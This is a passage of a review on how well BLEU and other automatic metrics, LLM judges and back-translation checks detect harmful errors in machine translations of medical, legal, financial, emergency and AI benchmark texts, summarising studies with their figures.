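*Benchmarking AI-Powered Translation of the EQ-5D-5L* (Vashisht, Ward and Muehlhausen, 2026) used BLEU and learned metrics to compare machine translations of a widely used health questionnaire with the official translations, which had gone through back-translation and interviews with patients. Four services translated the questionnaire's 43 segments into five European languages. In French, the services' median BLEU scores were only 0.10 to 0.22, while their median scores on COMET, a learned metric, were 0.90 to 0.91.

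Eleven comparisons between pairs of services showed a significant difference, ten of them on BLEU or METEOR. Vashisht and colleagues concluded that the services differed mostly in style and not in meaning. That may be right, but it depends on the learned metrics having measured meaning accurately, and no experts rated the translations to check.

The study also flagged the worst segments, those scoring at or below the 5th percentile on each metric. This flagged 158 segments by BLEU score and 60 by COMET score, which the researchers took to mean that BLEU was the most discriminating metric. But a percentile rule flags about the same number of segments for every metric unless many scores are tied at the bottom. Any short heading that differs from the reference gets a BLEU score of zero, so ties probably explain most of the extra BLEU flags.

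Some of those headings did contain errors. Google translated "Self-care", which on this form means washing and dressing, into French as "soins auto-administrés", or self-administered care. This translation had a BLEU score of 0, but a good synonym for a one-word heading would also score 0. Back-translation could miss the error, because the faulty heading might well become "self-care" again in English.

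### Heart scans, leaflets and CT reports

In *Echocardiography Report Translation and Inference Based on Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning of LLaMA Models*, Chiao, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained two small Llama models to translate English reports of heart ultrasound scans into Traditional Chinese and then write simpler summaries for patients. They measured BLEU, ROUGE, METEOR and perplexity, which is lower when text is more predictable to a language model. The larger model, with three billion parameters, had the most stable results.

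Chiao and colleagues concluded that clinics with limited equipment could feasibly use such a system. They trained the models on a single mid-range graphics card, which supports part of this conclusion. But the scores come from validation data, which developers use to choose between versions of a model, so the system may score lower on new reports. In a preliminary look at the errors, the researchers found oversimplified terms and minor invented content, and they want a person to check the output. The system also suggests treatments, and overlap with a reference doesn't measure whether a suggestion is medically sound.

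BLEU can also mislead when a translator is supposed to make a text easier to read. *Using AI to Translate and Simplify Spanish Orthopedic Medical Text* compared Google Translate with four ways of prompting GPT-4. Google Translate scored significantly higher on BLEU-1 and BLEU-2 than GPT-4 did with any of the four prompts. The study had no human participants, so it did not test which version patients would understand better.

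Translations with higher scores may still contain important errors. *Large Language Models in Radiologist–Patient Communication* describes a study in which Gupta and colleagues translated the conclusions of 100 CT scan reports into Hindi. Better prompts raised the BLEU score from 0.098 to 0.281, but clinicians still found omissions that affected details of the diagnosis.

### How common weak evaluation was

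Zappatore and Ruggieri (2024), in *Adopting machine translation in the healthcare sector*, reviewed 58 studies published between January 2015 and February 2023. People evaluated the translations in 46 of them, 33 used automatic metrics, and 21 did both. Human evaluation was therefore common, but many papers left out what a reader would need in order to trust it:

| Feature of the study | Number of studies, out of 58 |
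|---|---|
| Tested whether differences were statistically significant | 16 |
| Gave no details about the evaluators | 18 |
| Did not discuss the risks of a wrong translation | 25 |
| Discussed those risks adequately | 5 |

Nine studies mentioned an evaluation procedure but did not describe it in enough detail for other researchers to repeat it. The amount of material ranged from fewer than 100 sentences to thousands, and some papers did not report it.

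The reviewers also classified the studies by the translation quality each one reported, but the review's text and table are inconsistent for some studies. The text describes a study of emergency discharge instructions as the only one with very poor results, while the table lists it as good. The counts of methods are more useful than this classification, but they predate most research on LLMs, so they do not show whether evaluation has improved since.

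### Rating harm

A scale for rating harm has been in use for about a decade. *Evaluating the Accuracy of Google Translate for Diabetes Education Material* asked evaluators to score each sentence from 1 to 5 on fluency, adequacy, meaning and severity. A translation that added invented information could still get full marks for adequacy, but the meaning score covered such additions. Chen, Acosta and Barry (2017), in *Machine or Human?*, used the same four scores to test a translation app. On their severity scale, 1 meant "dangerous to patient", 2 meant that the error impaired care in some way, and 3 meant that it delayed necessary care.

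Both studies were tiny, with six sentences in the first and nine in the second. Martos, Fields and colleagues (2025), in *Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence vs Professionally Translated Discharge Instructions*, used a similar scale on a much larger sample from Seattle Children's Hospital. They published these examples:

| Score | Expected effect | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Harms patient | A nasogastric (feeding) tube becomes a "test tube" |
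| 2 | Impairs care | "Changes in sensation" after surgery becomes "changes in poetry" |
| 3 | Delays care | "Limping", a reason to call the cardiologist, becomes unintelligible |
| 4 | Unclear effect | "Lethargy" becomes "excessive sleeping" |
| 5 | No effect | "Call the Orthopedic Resident on-call" loses "on-call" |

The researchers counted errors scored 1 to 3 as clinically impactful.

The first and last of these errors get nearly the same BLEU score. With the English wording in the paper and sacreBLEU's default settings, the sentence that tells parents to check the "test tube" before each feeding scores 0.83, and the telephone instruction without "on-call" scores 0.84.

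### AI and professional discharge instructions

The Seattle study used 34 sets of instructions that the hospital had given to families between May 2023 and May 2024. The sets ranged from 76 to 1,177 words, and most were built from templates. Professional translators and Azure AI Translator, a conventional neural translation service from Microsoft, each translated all 34 into four languages. The AI translations were therefore made between May 2023 and September 2025, when the study appeared.

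The hospital had also considered an LLM. Its language staff preferred the conventional system after a small trial, and its informatics leaders worried that an LLM might invent content. Extra training on the hospital's own translations improved only the Vietnamese output, so the team used the standard version for the other languages.

To rate the results, the researchers divided the instructions into 148 sections of about 30 to 80 words. Two professional translators per language, who did not know which versions were machine-made, practised together and then scored about half of the sections each. Where they were unsure of an error's clinical effect, two paediatricians decided. These are the shares with at least one clinically impactful error:

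| Language | Sections: AI | Sections: professional | Whole instructions: AI | Whole instructions: professional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 7% | 7% | 24% | 12% |
| Simplified Chinese | 52% | 20% | 88% | 59% |
| Vietnamese | 41% | 14% | 82% | 38% |
| Somali | 92% | 13% | 97% | 32% |

The AI versions were significantly worse in every language except Spanish. Even in Spanish they were less fluent, and eight of the 34 AI-translated instructions contained a clinically impactful error, compared with four of the professional translations. That difference was not statistically significant, but with so few instructions the study could easily have missed a real difference.

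A family receives the whole document, so the last two columns are closer to what the family would experience. They also show that professional translation was far from perfect.

Comparisons within a language are more reliable than comparisons between languages. The same translator scored both versions of each instruction, so a strict rater would have been strict with both. But the raters differed between languages, and the higher error rate of the professional Chinese versions may partly reflect stricter raters. The study did not follow any patients, so the ratings are predictions of harm.

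Vietnamese had the highest BLEU scores in Li and colleagues' pilot, at 0.69 to 0.77, and they called its translations robust. In Seattle, however, 41% of the AI sections in Vietnamese had clinically impactful errors. The studies used different tools and texts, so their results do not contradict each other. Written Vietnamese puts spaces between syllables, so BLEU may count matching parts of words, and the Vietnamese scores cannot be compared with those for Arabic or Chinese.

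### Results with newer tools

Two studies from 2026 tested LLMs on emergency department instructions. In one, *Evaluating Spanish Translations of Emergency Department Discharge Instructions* (Carreras Tartak, Brewster and colleagues, 2026), Claude Sonnet translated 100 sets of instructions, and Spanish-speaking physicians and medical interpreters judged the translations accurate. This fits the Seattle result for Spanish, the language in which the older tool already came close to professional translators.

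*Assessment of Artificial Intelligence-based Translation Tools for Emergency Department Discharge Instructions* (Wu, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) tested the September 2024 versions of ChatGPT-4, Microsoft Copilot and Google Translate. Emergency physicians wrote four short instructions, and the tools translated them into Albanian, Brazilian Portuguese and Vietnamese. One professional medical translator per language rated the results without knowing which tool had produced them. ChatGPT-4 made no potentially harmful errors, but Copilot and Google Translate each made such errors in two Albanian instructions and one Portuguese instruction. One cause was mistranslated or unexplained abbreviations.

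That is a good result for ChatGPT-4, but it covers only 12 translations. A tool that made a harmful error in one translation out of five would still have about a 7% chance of making none in 12. The three tools' overall scores were also close, at 3.79, 3.60 and 3.50 out of 5.

None of the tools made a potentially harmful error in Vietnamese, unlike in the Seattle study. The newer tools may have been better, but the texts were also shorter, at 65 to 109 words, and the raters were different. Neither of the other two studies covered Somali or Chinese. Current models are considerably stronger than those in all three studies, so the Seattle figures may greatly overstate today's error rates, but measuring by how much would require repeating the study in the same languages.

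### MedlinePlus: BLEU and human ratings together

A few studies have used both automatic scores and human ratings. Riina, Patlolla and colleagues (2024), in *An Evaluation of English to Spanish Medical Translation by Large Language Models*, took 15,816 sentences from MedlinePlus, a health information site run by the US National Library of Medicine. The sentences covered diseases, laboratory tests, medicines and instructions for patients. Google Translate, two GPT models and Aguila, an LLM made for Spanish and Catalan, translated them into Spanish. Three student interpreters from a free clinic then graded 100 sentences from each system from 1 to 5:

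| System | BLEU | Adequacy | Fluency | Patient-friendliness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Translate | 0.493 | 4.72 | 4.89 | 4.90 |
| GPT-4o | 0.482 | 4.79 | 4.95 | 4.97 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.449 | 4.76 | 4.81 | 4.92 |
| Aguila | 0.056 | 3.64 | 3.38 | 2.91 |

BLEU scores correctly ranked Aguila as by far the worst system. Aguila also made dangerous errors, such as translating a statement that a medicine is absorbed well as "is not absorbed well".

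BLEU did not predict how Google Translate, GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 ranked on adequacy. Google Translate had the highest BLEU score but the lowest adequacy, and GPT-4o was significantly better than Google on adequacy. GPT-3.5's BLEU score was significantly lower than Google's, but the interpreters found no significant difference between the two. The correlation between BLEU and adequacy is 0.99 across all four systems and −0.32 without Aguila. The 0.99 depends almost entirely on Aguila, which performed very poorly, and three systems are too few for the −0.32 to mean much.

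The researchers did not report a correlation for single sentences, so the study does not show whether BLEU could have identified the worst translations in a system's output. The interpreters also graded one system at a time, which could have led them to settle on a usual score for each. They rated whether the translations kept the meaning, but not how an error might affect a patient.

### Radiology reports

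*Fluent but not fail-safe* (Seibold, Leichenich and colleagues, 2026), a study from Heidelberg, is the closest existing test of BLEU as a safety check. The researchers used DeepL to translate 310 German radiology reports into English on 27 January 2026. Eight radiologists, six of them still in training, scored the translations from 1 to 5 and corrected any wording they thought wrong. All eight read the same 30 reports, and one radiologist read each of the other 280.

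About 65% of the scores were 4 or 5 (good or excellent), and 11% were 1 or 2 (unusable or poor). But some errors changed the diagnosis or the body part. DeepL translated "Mehrsklerosierung", which means increased hardening of tissue such as bone, as "multiple sclerosis". In another report, it changed the location of a finding from a joint within a finger or toe to one at the base of a toe.

Seibold and colleagues then tested whether automatic methods could pick out the translations that needed review. They counted a report as needing review if at least one of the eight readers had scored it 2 or lower, which was true of 18 of the 30 shared reports. They measured success by AUC, the probability that a method ranks a random report that needs review as worse than a random one that does not. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5. BLEU, chrF++, BERTScore, COMET-QE and two LLM judges all scored between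 0.51 and 0.65, and none was significantly better than chance.

BLEU failed here even though the conditions favoured it. Its references were the readers' own corrections of the DeepL text, so it in effect measured how much the readers had changed, and did not penalise DeepL for harmless differences from an independent translation. A direct measure of the amount of editing also failed, perhaps because the only correction a report needs may be to the diagnosis.

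Part of the difficulty was that the readers barely agreed on how good each translation was (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.078), and a single strict reader could put a report on the list. When the researchers required low scores from at least two readers, eight reports remained. The LLM judges then reached 0.79 (Claude Sonnet 4) and 0.77 (GPT-5.1), while BLEU and the other conventional metrics stayed at or below 0.64. With so few reports, the size of the LLM judges' advantage is very uncertain.

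BLEU did better at following the readers' average opinion. The next table uses Spearman correlations, which compare the order of two sets of values and range from −1 to 1. A good metric should have a positive correlation with the quality score and a negative one with the number of readers who made corrections:

| Method | Average quality score | Number of readers who corrected the report |
|---|---|---|
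| BERTScore | 0.59 | −0.70 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.52 | −0.49 |
| BLEU | 0.43 | −0.43 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.41 | −0.42 |
| COMET-QE | 0.35 | −0.21 |
| chrF++ | 0.35 | −0.51 |

A hospital could use BLEU to get some idea of which reports readers would like less on average, but still miss the ones that one radiologist considered unusable.

The researchers also used BLEU to compare the readers' corrected versions with each other. They took the average of 83 out of 100 as evidence that experts agree more about corrections than about scores. But all the corrected versions started from the same DeepL text, so they would share most of their words anyway. If two readers each replaced a different word in a 33-word passage, their versions would have a BLEU score of about 83 without a single correction in common. Several readers often changed the same phrase, which is better evidence of agreement.

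The team used those corrections to train a model that predicts which short stretches of text a radiologist would edit. It reached an AUC of 0.73 for stretches that at least six of the eight readers had changed. Unlike a score for the whole report, its output directs the reviewer to particular words. Nobody has yet tested whether this saves time or prevents missed errors.

### The missing test of BLEU against harm

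No published study appears to have directly compared BLEU or ROUGE scores with ratings of clinical harm for the same translated patient documents. The Heidelberg readers judged quality and the need for correction, but not the likely effect on a patient.

The Seattle study collected most of the data needed for such a test. Each of its 148 sections per language has an AI translation with a harm rating and a professional translation that could serve as the reference. Researchers could score the AI translations with BLEU and check whether the sections with clinically impactful errors scored lower than the rest. They would first have to correct the professional translations, because 7% to 20% of those sections also had such errors. Chinese and Vietnamese would be the most informative languages, since the Spanish AI translations had only 10 sections with clinically impactful errors and the Somali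 ones had only 12 sections without them.

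## Legal, financial, emergency and AI-safety texts

Fewer studies cover legal, financial and emergency translation than medical translation, and many of them compare automatic scores only with each other. Exact wording can matter more in a contract or a financial report than in a patient leaflet, so overlap metrics ought to suit legal and financial texts.

### Why exact wording matters in law

A change in wording that would be harmless in a newspaper can alter a legal duty. For example, a contract might say that "the supplier shall notify the customer within ten days of any defect in the goods". If a translation has "damage" instead of "defect", the supplier could keep quiet about a design fault that hasn't damaged anything yet. Lawyers also tend to assume that different words in a contract mean different things, so a translator who alternates between "goods" and "products" risks causing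 a dispute.

Departures from a good reference are therefore more suspect in a contract than in most other texts. But as with medical text, BLEU doesn't distinguish dangerous departures from harmless ones. The versions with "must notify" and "may notify" both have a BLEU-4 of 0.82, although only "must notify" keeps the supplier's duty.

### Swiss lawyers' marks

Switzerland publishes its federal laws in German, French and Italian, so researchers have a large supply of official translations to use as references. In *SwiLTra-Bench*, Niklaus, Merane and colleagues (2025) had legal experts grade translations of laws and of headnotes, the short summaries of court decisions, for completeness and accuracy but not style. The experts were co-authors of the paper and had at least a bachelor's degree in Swiss law.

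Each translation started with full marks. An unusual but correct legal term cost one point out of ten, a wrong or missing one cost two, and a critical error, such as a reference to the wrong law, cost four. The annotation guide includes three worked examples. SacreBLEU's default settings give the scores in the last column:

| Difference from the official translation | Mark in the guide (0–10) | BLEU-4 |
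|---|---|---|
| "may only be granted if" for "may be issued only if" | 10 | 0.48 |
| Unusual but correct German wording for bank secrecy | 9 | 0.55 |
| Cites the stock exchange act instead of the patents act, twice | 6 | 0.36 |

If the last translation cited the right act, it would get full marks, but its BLEU score would rise only to 0.41. The harmless rewording in the first row lowers the score far more than the wrong citation does.

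Two experts marked each translation. The researchers set aside those on which the marks differed by 30 points or more out of 100, then compared the average marks with the automatic scores. These are the Spearman correlations:

| Metric | Correlation with experts' marks | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| METEOR | 0.16 | 0.06 to 0.26 |
| BERTScore | 0.16 | 0.07 to 0.27 |
| GEMBA-MQM (LLM judge) | 0.29 | 0.19 to 0.38 |
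| BLEURT | 0.36 | 0.26 to 0.45 |
| XCOMET-XXL | 0.48 | 0.40 to 0.57 |
| SwiLTra-Judge (LLM judges) | 0.54 | 0.45 to 0.61 |

The comparison leaves out BLEU and chrF because the researchers treated them as scores for whole test sets. METEOR, the only overlap metric included, did poorly even though it can give credit for synonyms and shared stems. The best result came from a combination of LLM judges that followed the experts' system of deductions. The researchers chose this combination after testing 24 set-ups against the same marks, so its small lead over XCOMET-XXL might disappear on new text.

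The experts' marks were not very consistent either. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.56 for laws and 0.41 for headnotes, both below the usual minimum of 0.667. The paper also gives the number of marked translations as 200 in one place and 400 in another, so the confidence intervals may be too narrow.

The published scores allow a rough comparison of whole systems too. These are the results for laws:

| System | Experts' mark (0–100) | METEOR | chrF |
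|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.6 | 52.2 | 73.2 |
| o1 | 89.9 | 55.9 | 66.8 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, fine-tuned | 85.7 | 64.4 | 76.9 |
| MADLAD-400-7B | 83.8 | 57.1 | 61.9 |

METEOR puts five of the six pairs of systems in the wrong order, and chrF gets two wrong. Both rank Qwen first, probably because it had picked up the wording of the official Swiss translations used in its extra training. On headnotes, METEOR gets five pairs right and chrF only three. These counts could easily change because there are only four systems, and the experts saw only a sample of the text that the metrics scored.

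The only result for BLEU itself comes from a comparison with other automatic scores, without experts. Among fine-tuned Qwen models of different sizes, BLEU and chrF tended to fall as the scores from XCOMET and an LLM judge rose. From the smallest model to the largest, chrF fell from 78.7 to 76.8, while the LLM judge's score rose from 52 to 83 out of 100. Niklaus and colleagues suggest that meaning may matter more than exact terms in legal text, though their own marking scheme still gives exact terms some weight by taking off a point for an unusual but correct term.

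Other legal studies also rely on people for the final judgement. *TransLaw* (2025) had ten certified legal translators rate translated Hong Kong judgments from 0 to 10 on three qualities, which it combines as follows:

Score = 0.6 × accuracy of legal meaning + 0.3 × coherence + 0.1 × style

Even with this weighting, a polished translation that scored 5 for accuracy and 10 for everything else would get 7 overall. *Reasoning Before Translation* (2026) uses chrF, METEOR and two learned metrics, and checks them against human ratings of a sample. The paper estimates that GEMBA-MQM would cost more than $3,000 and does not rely on it. Cost helps explain why overlap metrics remain common in legal research.

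### Financial terms at the European Central Bank

Everyday words often have a special sense in financial texts. The French "couverture", for example, can mean "blanket", but in an investment report it means "hedge". Slator's *Researchers Present DOLFIN, a New Test Set for AI Translation* quotes the test set's creators as saying that many financial documents also define terms that a translation must respect throughout.

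*The Impact of Domain-Specific Terminology on Machine Translation for Finance* (Oncevay, Smiley and Liu, 2025) tested whether general translation scores reflect how accurately financial terms are translated. The study used 531 passages that the European Central Bank had published in 22 languages. Five openly available models translated the passages into English, and the study measured how many of the financial terms in the English reference appeared in the translations. It used chrF++ and COMET as general scores, but not BLEU.

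When scores were averaged for each of the 21 source languages, term accuracy correlated with chrF++ at 0.85 for the translation model MADLAD and 0.96 for Aya 23, a multilingual LLM. Its correlation with COMET was 0.91 for Aya 23 but only 0.36, and not statistically significant, for MADLAD.

The strong correlations with chrF++ are of limited use to a bank, which usually has to choose between systems for one language pair. Aya 23 translated poorly from the Baltic and Uralic languages, so it lost financial terms along with many other words, and both scores fell. For comparisons between systems on one language pair, *On the Evaluation of Machine Translation for Terminology Consistency* reports only a mild correlation between BLEU and term accuracy.

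The link was also much weaker for single passages. In no language did MADLAD's correlation between term accuracy and chrF++ exceed 0.46. The researchers' formula may account for some of the drop:

Passage score for terms = term accuracy × number of terms / number of words

A 30-word passage with three terms, all translated correctly, scores 0.10, while a 60-word passage with three correct terms scores 0.05. The formula therefore measures the density of terms in a passage as well as how accurately the model translated them.

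Oncevay and colleagues had no human raters but read some of the output themselves. Aya 23 translated the Finnish version of "a leap of faith" as "a lot of fear of failure", which could make a bank's outlook seem gloomier than it was. It also wrote "per cent" where the reference had "%", a harmless difference that lowers chrF++.

### High scores and missing terms

*HardMTBench* tests translation between Chinese and English in 12 fields. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *HardMTBench*, selected 10,000 difficult pairs of passages and tested 22 systems in both directions, without giving them a glossary. This table shows average scores for five of the fields, with term accuracy based on the terms marked in each pair of passages:

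| Field | LLM judge (0–100) | XCOMET-XXL (0–100) | Term accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | 92.0 | 75.5 | 58.5% |
| Law | 91.9 | 77.7 | 58.6% |
| Healthcare | 90.6 | 75.8 | 61.4% |
| Science and technology | 87.7 | 72.7 | 66.1% |
| History | 75.7 | 39.0 | 44.8% |

The LLM judge scored finance and law highest, yet about two in five of their terms do not match the reference. Some of these mismatches are presumably errors that the judge missed. Others are correct synonyms that exact matching counts as wrong, which is why the researchers call their term accuracy a lower bound.

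Only specialists could say how many of the mismatches are real errors. People checked 600 of the passage pairs and found 95% of the reference translations adequate, but they did not rate the systems' translations. Li and colleagues say these metrics still have to be tested against human judgement on difficult specialist text. They did not report BLEU scores, so the study can't show whether BLEU would have tracked quality or terminology better.

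### Simplified emergency messages

People who know little of the local language may need a flood or earthquake warning in simple words. Castaldo, Staiano and colleagues (2026), in *Translating Under Pressure*, trained a small model to translate Italian text about crises into English. They then trained it further to prefer simple wording, with a target of A2, the elementary level on the European scale for language learners. The last column gives Flesch reading ease, a formula based on the length of words and sentences, in which a higher score means easier text:

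| Version of the model | BLEU | chrF | COMET | Reading ease |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.41 | 66.6 | 0.88 | 29.4 |
| Trained on crisis text | 0.39 | 64.4 | 0.87 | 32.5 |
| Trained on crisis text, then on simple wording | 0.21 | 47.4 | 0.82 | 46.1 |
| Trained on simple wording only | 0.07 | 31.1 | 0.73 | 74.4 |

Simplification cut the crisis-trained model's BLEU score by nearly half but its COMET score by only 6%. Based on these figures alone, harmless rewording could account for most of the BLEU loss.

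Two annotators with translation expertise then rated 250 passages from the crisis-trained model and 250 from its simplified version. The average rating fell from 95 to 83 out of 100, and the number of marked errors rose from 56 to 213, so some of the loss was real. Of the 213 errors, 161 were minor. The most common kinds were undertranslation, where the English is vaguer than the Italian, and omission. In one passage, the "disastrous impact" of floods became "the impact".

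Even these ratings don't show whether the simplified version is worse for its readers. An annotator who compares it closely with the source will mark down a vaguer word, even though the researchers wanted the model to use it. Only a test with readers, such as asking them what they would do after reading the message, could show whether it still works. Castaldo and colleagues leave such a test to future work.

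The human evaluation did not include the easiest version to read, which had a BLEU score of 0.07. The researchers treat its low scores as a sign of severe quality loss. They are probably right, but the accurate plain-language instruction about the nurse had an even lower BLEU score. The version the researchers preferred was still hard to read. By another readability formula, it required nearly 13 years of schooling, well above elementary English.

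The published examples also include passages about disability and internet regulation, so the results may not apply to short warnings. The results also do not show how well such a system would work in other languages. *LLM-Powered Automatic Translation and Urgency in Crisis Scenarios* (2026) reports that the performance of both LLMs and dedicated translation systems varied widely on COVID-19 texts in 30 languages.

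### Test questions for AI models

Researchers often test AI models in other languages by machine-translating English questions, so a translation error can look like a weakness in the model. Suppose a medical question asks "which drug should not be given to a patient with asthma" and the translation drops "not". The answer key still lists the one unsuitable drug. A model that knows the subject will pick one of the suitable drugs and be marked wrong, so on this question it will score lower than a model that guesses among the four options, which will be marked right a quarter of the time.

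In AI-safety tests, translation errors can make a model look safer or less safe than it is. Many such tests send a model harmful requests and count how often it refuses. If "how do I poison a dog" becomes "how do I treat a poisoned dog", a model that gives helpful advice may look unsafe. If the request becomes gibberish, a model that would have answered the original may fail to answer and so look safe.

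BLEU is awkward for checking a machine-translated test set because it requires a human translation for comparison, and anyone who had one for every question could use it as the test set instead. Evaluators can compute BLEU on a sample that humans have also translated, or compare the original English with a back-translation. Back-translation can hide an error by reversing it, as it might with the "self-care" heading in the health questionnaire.

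BLEU can still help researchers choose between translation systems. *Enabling Multilingual Privacy Policy Audits* (2026) translated collections of privacy policies whose content was already labelled, and used BLEU, chrF, METEOR and COMET to compare GPT-4o with eTranslation, the European Union's translation service. None of these metrics has a fixed threshold for adequate legal translation, so the paper used the scores only to compare the two systems, not to guarantee accuracy.

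### How HealMed checked its questions

*HealMed* (HealMed Research Team, 2026) used medical experts instead. It contains 1,000 English test items and their translations into eight languages. Two bilingual experts compared each machine translation with the English and rated its accuracy, fluency and completeness from 1 to 5. The first expert corrected the translation where necessary, and the second checked the correction. The project took two years and involved 23 physicians and other medical experts.

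The researchers then gave 14 models the multiple-choice and logic questions in both versions, before and after correction. The last column of this table gives the average size of the change in the models' accuracy, whether up or down, after adjusting for any change on the English questions:

| Language | Accuracy of translation | Fluency | Completeness | Words revised | Change in models' accuracy |
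|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 4.92 | 4.92 | 4.85 | 1.0% | under 3.8 points |
| German | 4.87 | 4.75 | 4.83 | 12.1% | under 3.8 points |
| Thai | 4.71 | 4.79 | 4.93 | 9.1% | 4.9 points |
| Swahili | 4.50 | 4.57 | 4.63 | 1.8% | 3.8 points |
| Zulu | 4.60 | 4.68 | 4.92 | 1.1% | 5.8 points |

In Zulu, the experts revised only about one word in 90, yet the models' accuracy changed by an average of 5.8 points. If those revisions were mostly single words scattered through the text, the machine translations would have a BLEU score of about 97 against the corrected versions. A score that high would suggest the original translations were safe to use.

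Some of that change may be due to chance. Each of the six question sets had only about 100 items per language, so one different answer moves a model's accuracy on a set by about one percentage point. Random increases and decreases also don't cancel out when researchers average the size of each change and ignore its direction. Even on the corrected questions, the models scored 28.9 points lower in Zulu than in English, so translation errors are unlikely to be the main reason for the gap.

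Corrections sometimes lowered the models' scores. For questions that required a written answer, an LLM judge gave lower scores on the corrected version in 18 of 24 combinations of language and data set. The researchers suspect that the judge gave higher scores to answers that matched the literal wording of machine translation. These results concern medical knowledge and do not measure how much translation errors would change the results of a safety test.

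The amount of correction was also a poor guide to the number of translation errors. The German figure includes repairs to formatting and character encoding. Thai clinicians keep many technical terms in English because no authoritative Thai version exists, so changing a translated term back to English may only follow local practice.

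## Other checks, and what BLEU still adds to them

A doctor who has just machine-translated a discharge sheet has no human translation of it, so the doctor can't use BLEU or ROUGE to check it. Several other checks need only the source and the machine translation. The best of them match human ratings more closely than BLEU does, but they miss different errors, and developers can tune a system to score well on some of them without improving its translations.

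### Learned metrics, with and without a reference

COMET starts with a language model that converts a sentence into an embedding. It does this for the source, the candidate and the reference, and a smaller network turns the three embeddings into one score. Developers train the network on translations that people have already rated, adjusting it to reduce this error:

Training error = (predicted score − human score)²

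MetricX is also trained on human ratings, but it predicts an error score from 0 to 25, where lower is better. XCOMET gives a score and marks the words that seem wrong. Quality estimation versions, such as COMET-QE, CometKiwi and MetricX-QE, do not need a reference translation, so a hospital can run them on new text.

This training doesn't require the network to check each fact. If few of the rated translations contained a wrong dose, the network has had little chance to learn that "50 mg" for "5 mg" is a worse error than a clumsy phrase. Some learned metrics are also less accurate on biomedical text. And a single score doesn't show a reviewer where the errors are.

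Quality estimation can also give a high score to fluent text in the wrong language, a common failure according to the *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems*. Its Egyptian Arabic results may include an example. CometKiwi, MetricX and XCOMET rated Shy-hunyuan-MT above Gemini 2.5 Pro, while two LLM judges rated Gemini higher, one of them by 84.5 to 75.0. The judges' prompt named the target language, and many systems in that test wrote Modern Standard Arabic instead of Egyptian. This could explain the disagreement, but the automatic scores alone aren't enough to confirm it.

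### LLM judges

The simplest LLM judge receives the source and the translation and returns a score from 0 to 100. With error-span prompting, the LLM quotes each faulty phrase and gives its severity and often its type. A program then adds up penalties for the errors, much as it would for errors marked by a human MQM annotator. GEMBA is a family of prompts that includes both kinds. A list of errors is more useful to a reviewer than a score. The prompt can also include information that COMET can't use, such as who the intended reader is.

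Merx and colleagues compared an LLM judge, Gemini 3 Flash, with two other metrics in their 2026 study of translations for particular audiences. Native speakers rated 160 translations in each of five languages. These are the Pearson correlations with their ratings of translation quality:

| Language | LLM judge | XCOMET-XL | chrF++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | 0.87 | 0.56 | 0.36 |
| Indonesian | 0.87 | 0.27 | 0.41 |
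| Ukrainian | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.51 |
| Khmer | 0.73 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| Javanese | 0.74 | 0.62 | 0.35 |

The judge did clearly better in every language, and giving it a reference translation made little difference. It had an advantage because its prompt included the instruction about audience and tone. It was less reliable at rating how well a translation suited its audience, with correlations from about 0.54 in Khmer to 0.82 in French.

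Many hospitals can't send patient records to an outside company, so small models that run on local computers are especially relevant. Guttmann and colleagues tested three open models with up to 30 billion parameters on WMT's 2025 data for three language pairs. When ranking whole systems, Qwen3 had a soft pairwise accuracy of 0.83 and Gemma 3 had 0.82. COMET-22 had 0.73, CometKiwi had 0.60, and the much larger Gemini 2.5 Pro had 0.87.

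The small models were much worse at judging single passages and at finding errors. When marking errors in the text, the best of them matched human raters with an F1 of about 10%, while two humans matched each other with an F1 of 30% to 37%. Qwen3 listed about 44,000 errors in the Czech–German translations, but the researchers discarded half of them because the quoted phrase was not in the translation or the error was a duplicate. They also evaluated each paragraph separately to save memory, so their method cannot detect when a medicine's name changes between paragraphs.

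Larger models with better prompts find far more. Popov, Bokhyan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Prompts*, had three professional linguists mark the errors in each of 600 English–Russian translations. They used two linguists' marks as the standard and scored the third linguist and the automatic methods against them:

| Annotator | Severe errors found | Severe marks that were correct |
|---|---|---|
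| Third expert | 65% | 65% |
| WMT's own annotators | 27% | 63% |
| XCOMET-XXL | 34% | 37% |
| GEMBA-MQM, using GPT-5.4 | 45% | 51% |
| ORBIT, one LLM call | 75% | 64% |
| ORBIT, three LLMs combined | 82% | 71% |

ORBIT is the researchers' own method, and they estimate that it costs about a twentieth as much as expert annotation. They chose its settings after many trials on the same translations, so it may do less well on new text, though several of the settings also helped in five other language pairs. None of the test material was specifically medical or legal.

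In the same study, when GPT-5.2 was the judge, its F1 for finding errors ranged from 27% to 39% depending on the instructions in the prompt. The best of these prompts did slightly worse with worked examples from WMT's annotations added, but better with examples that several experts had agreed on. A hospital that reads that "LLM judges match experts" would need to know which model and prompt the researchers used.

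The reliability of LLM judges also depends on the language. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25* used Cohere's Command A as one of its judges for 30 language pairs, although the model officially supports only 23 languages. There is also still little evidence that LLM judges work well on specialised text. In the Heidelberg radiology study, they could not reliably identify the reports that needed review.

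### Back-translation and questions

A doctor who can't read Chinese can check a Chinese translation by having a program translate it back into English and then comparing the result with the original. This needs no special software, and it shows errors in a language the doctor understands. But an error in the back-translation may come from either translation step, and the second step can also hide an error made in the first.

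AskQE, Ki and colleagues' method, adds questions to back-translation. An LLM first lists the separate facts in the source, and a second model removes any that the source contradicts. An LLM then uses the remaining facts to write roughly three questions per passage and answers each question twice, once from the source and once from the back-translation. A program scores how closely each pair of answers matches and averages the scores.

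For the instruction "take one tablet twice a day and do not drink alcohol", one question might be "May the patient drink alcohol?" If the translation lost "not", the answer is "no" from the source and "yes" from the back-translation. The doctor sees the consequence of the error without finding it in the sentence. BLEU is one of the five measures Ki and colleagues tried for comparing the answers.

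The check can only catch errors that its questions cover. If no question is about which knee the surgeon operated on, the check will miss a swap of left and right. In tests with deliberately added errors, AskQE gave clearly lower scores to translations with changes of meaning than to those with spelling mistakes, but it had trouble with changes of degree, such as "very small" for "small".

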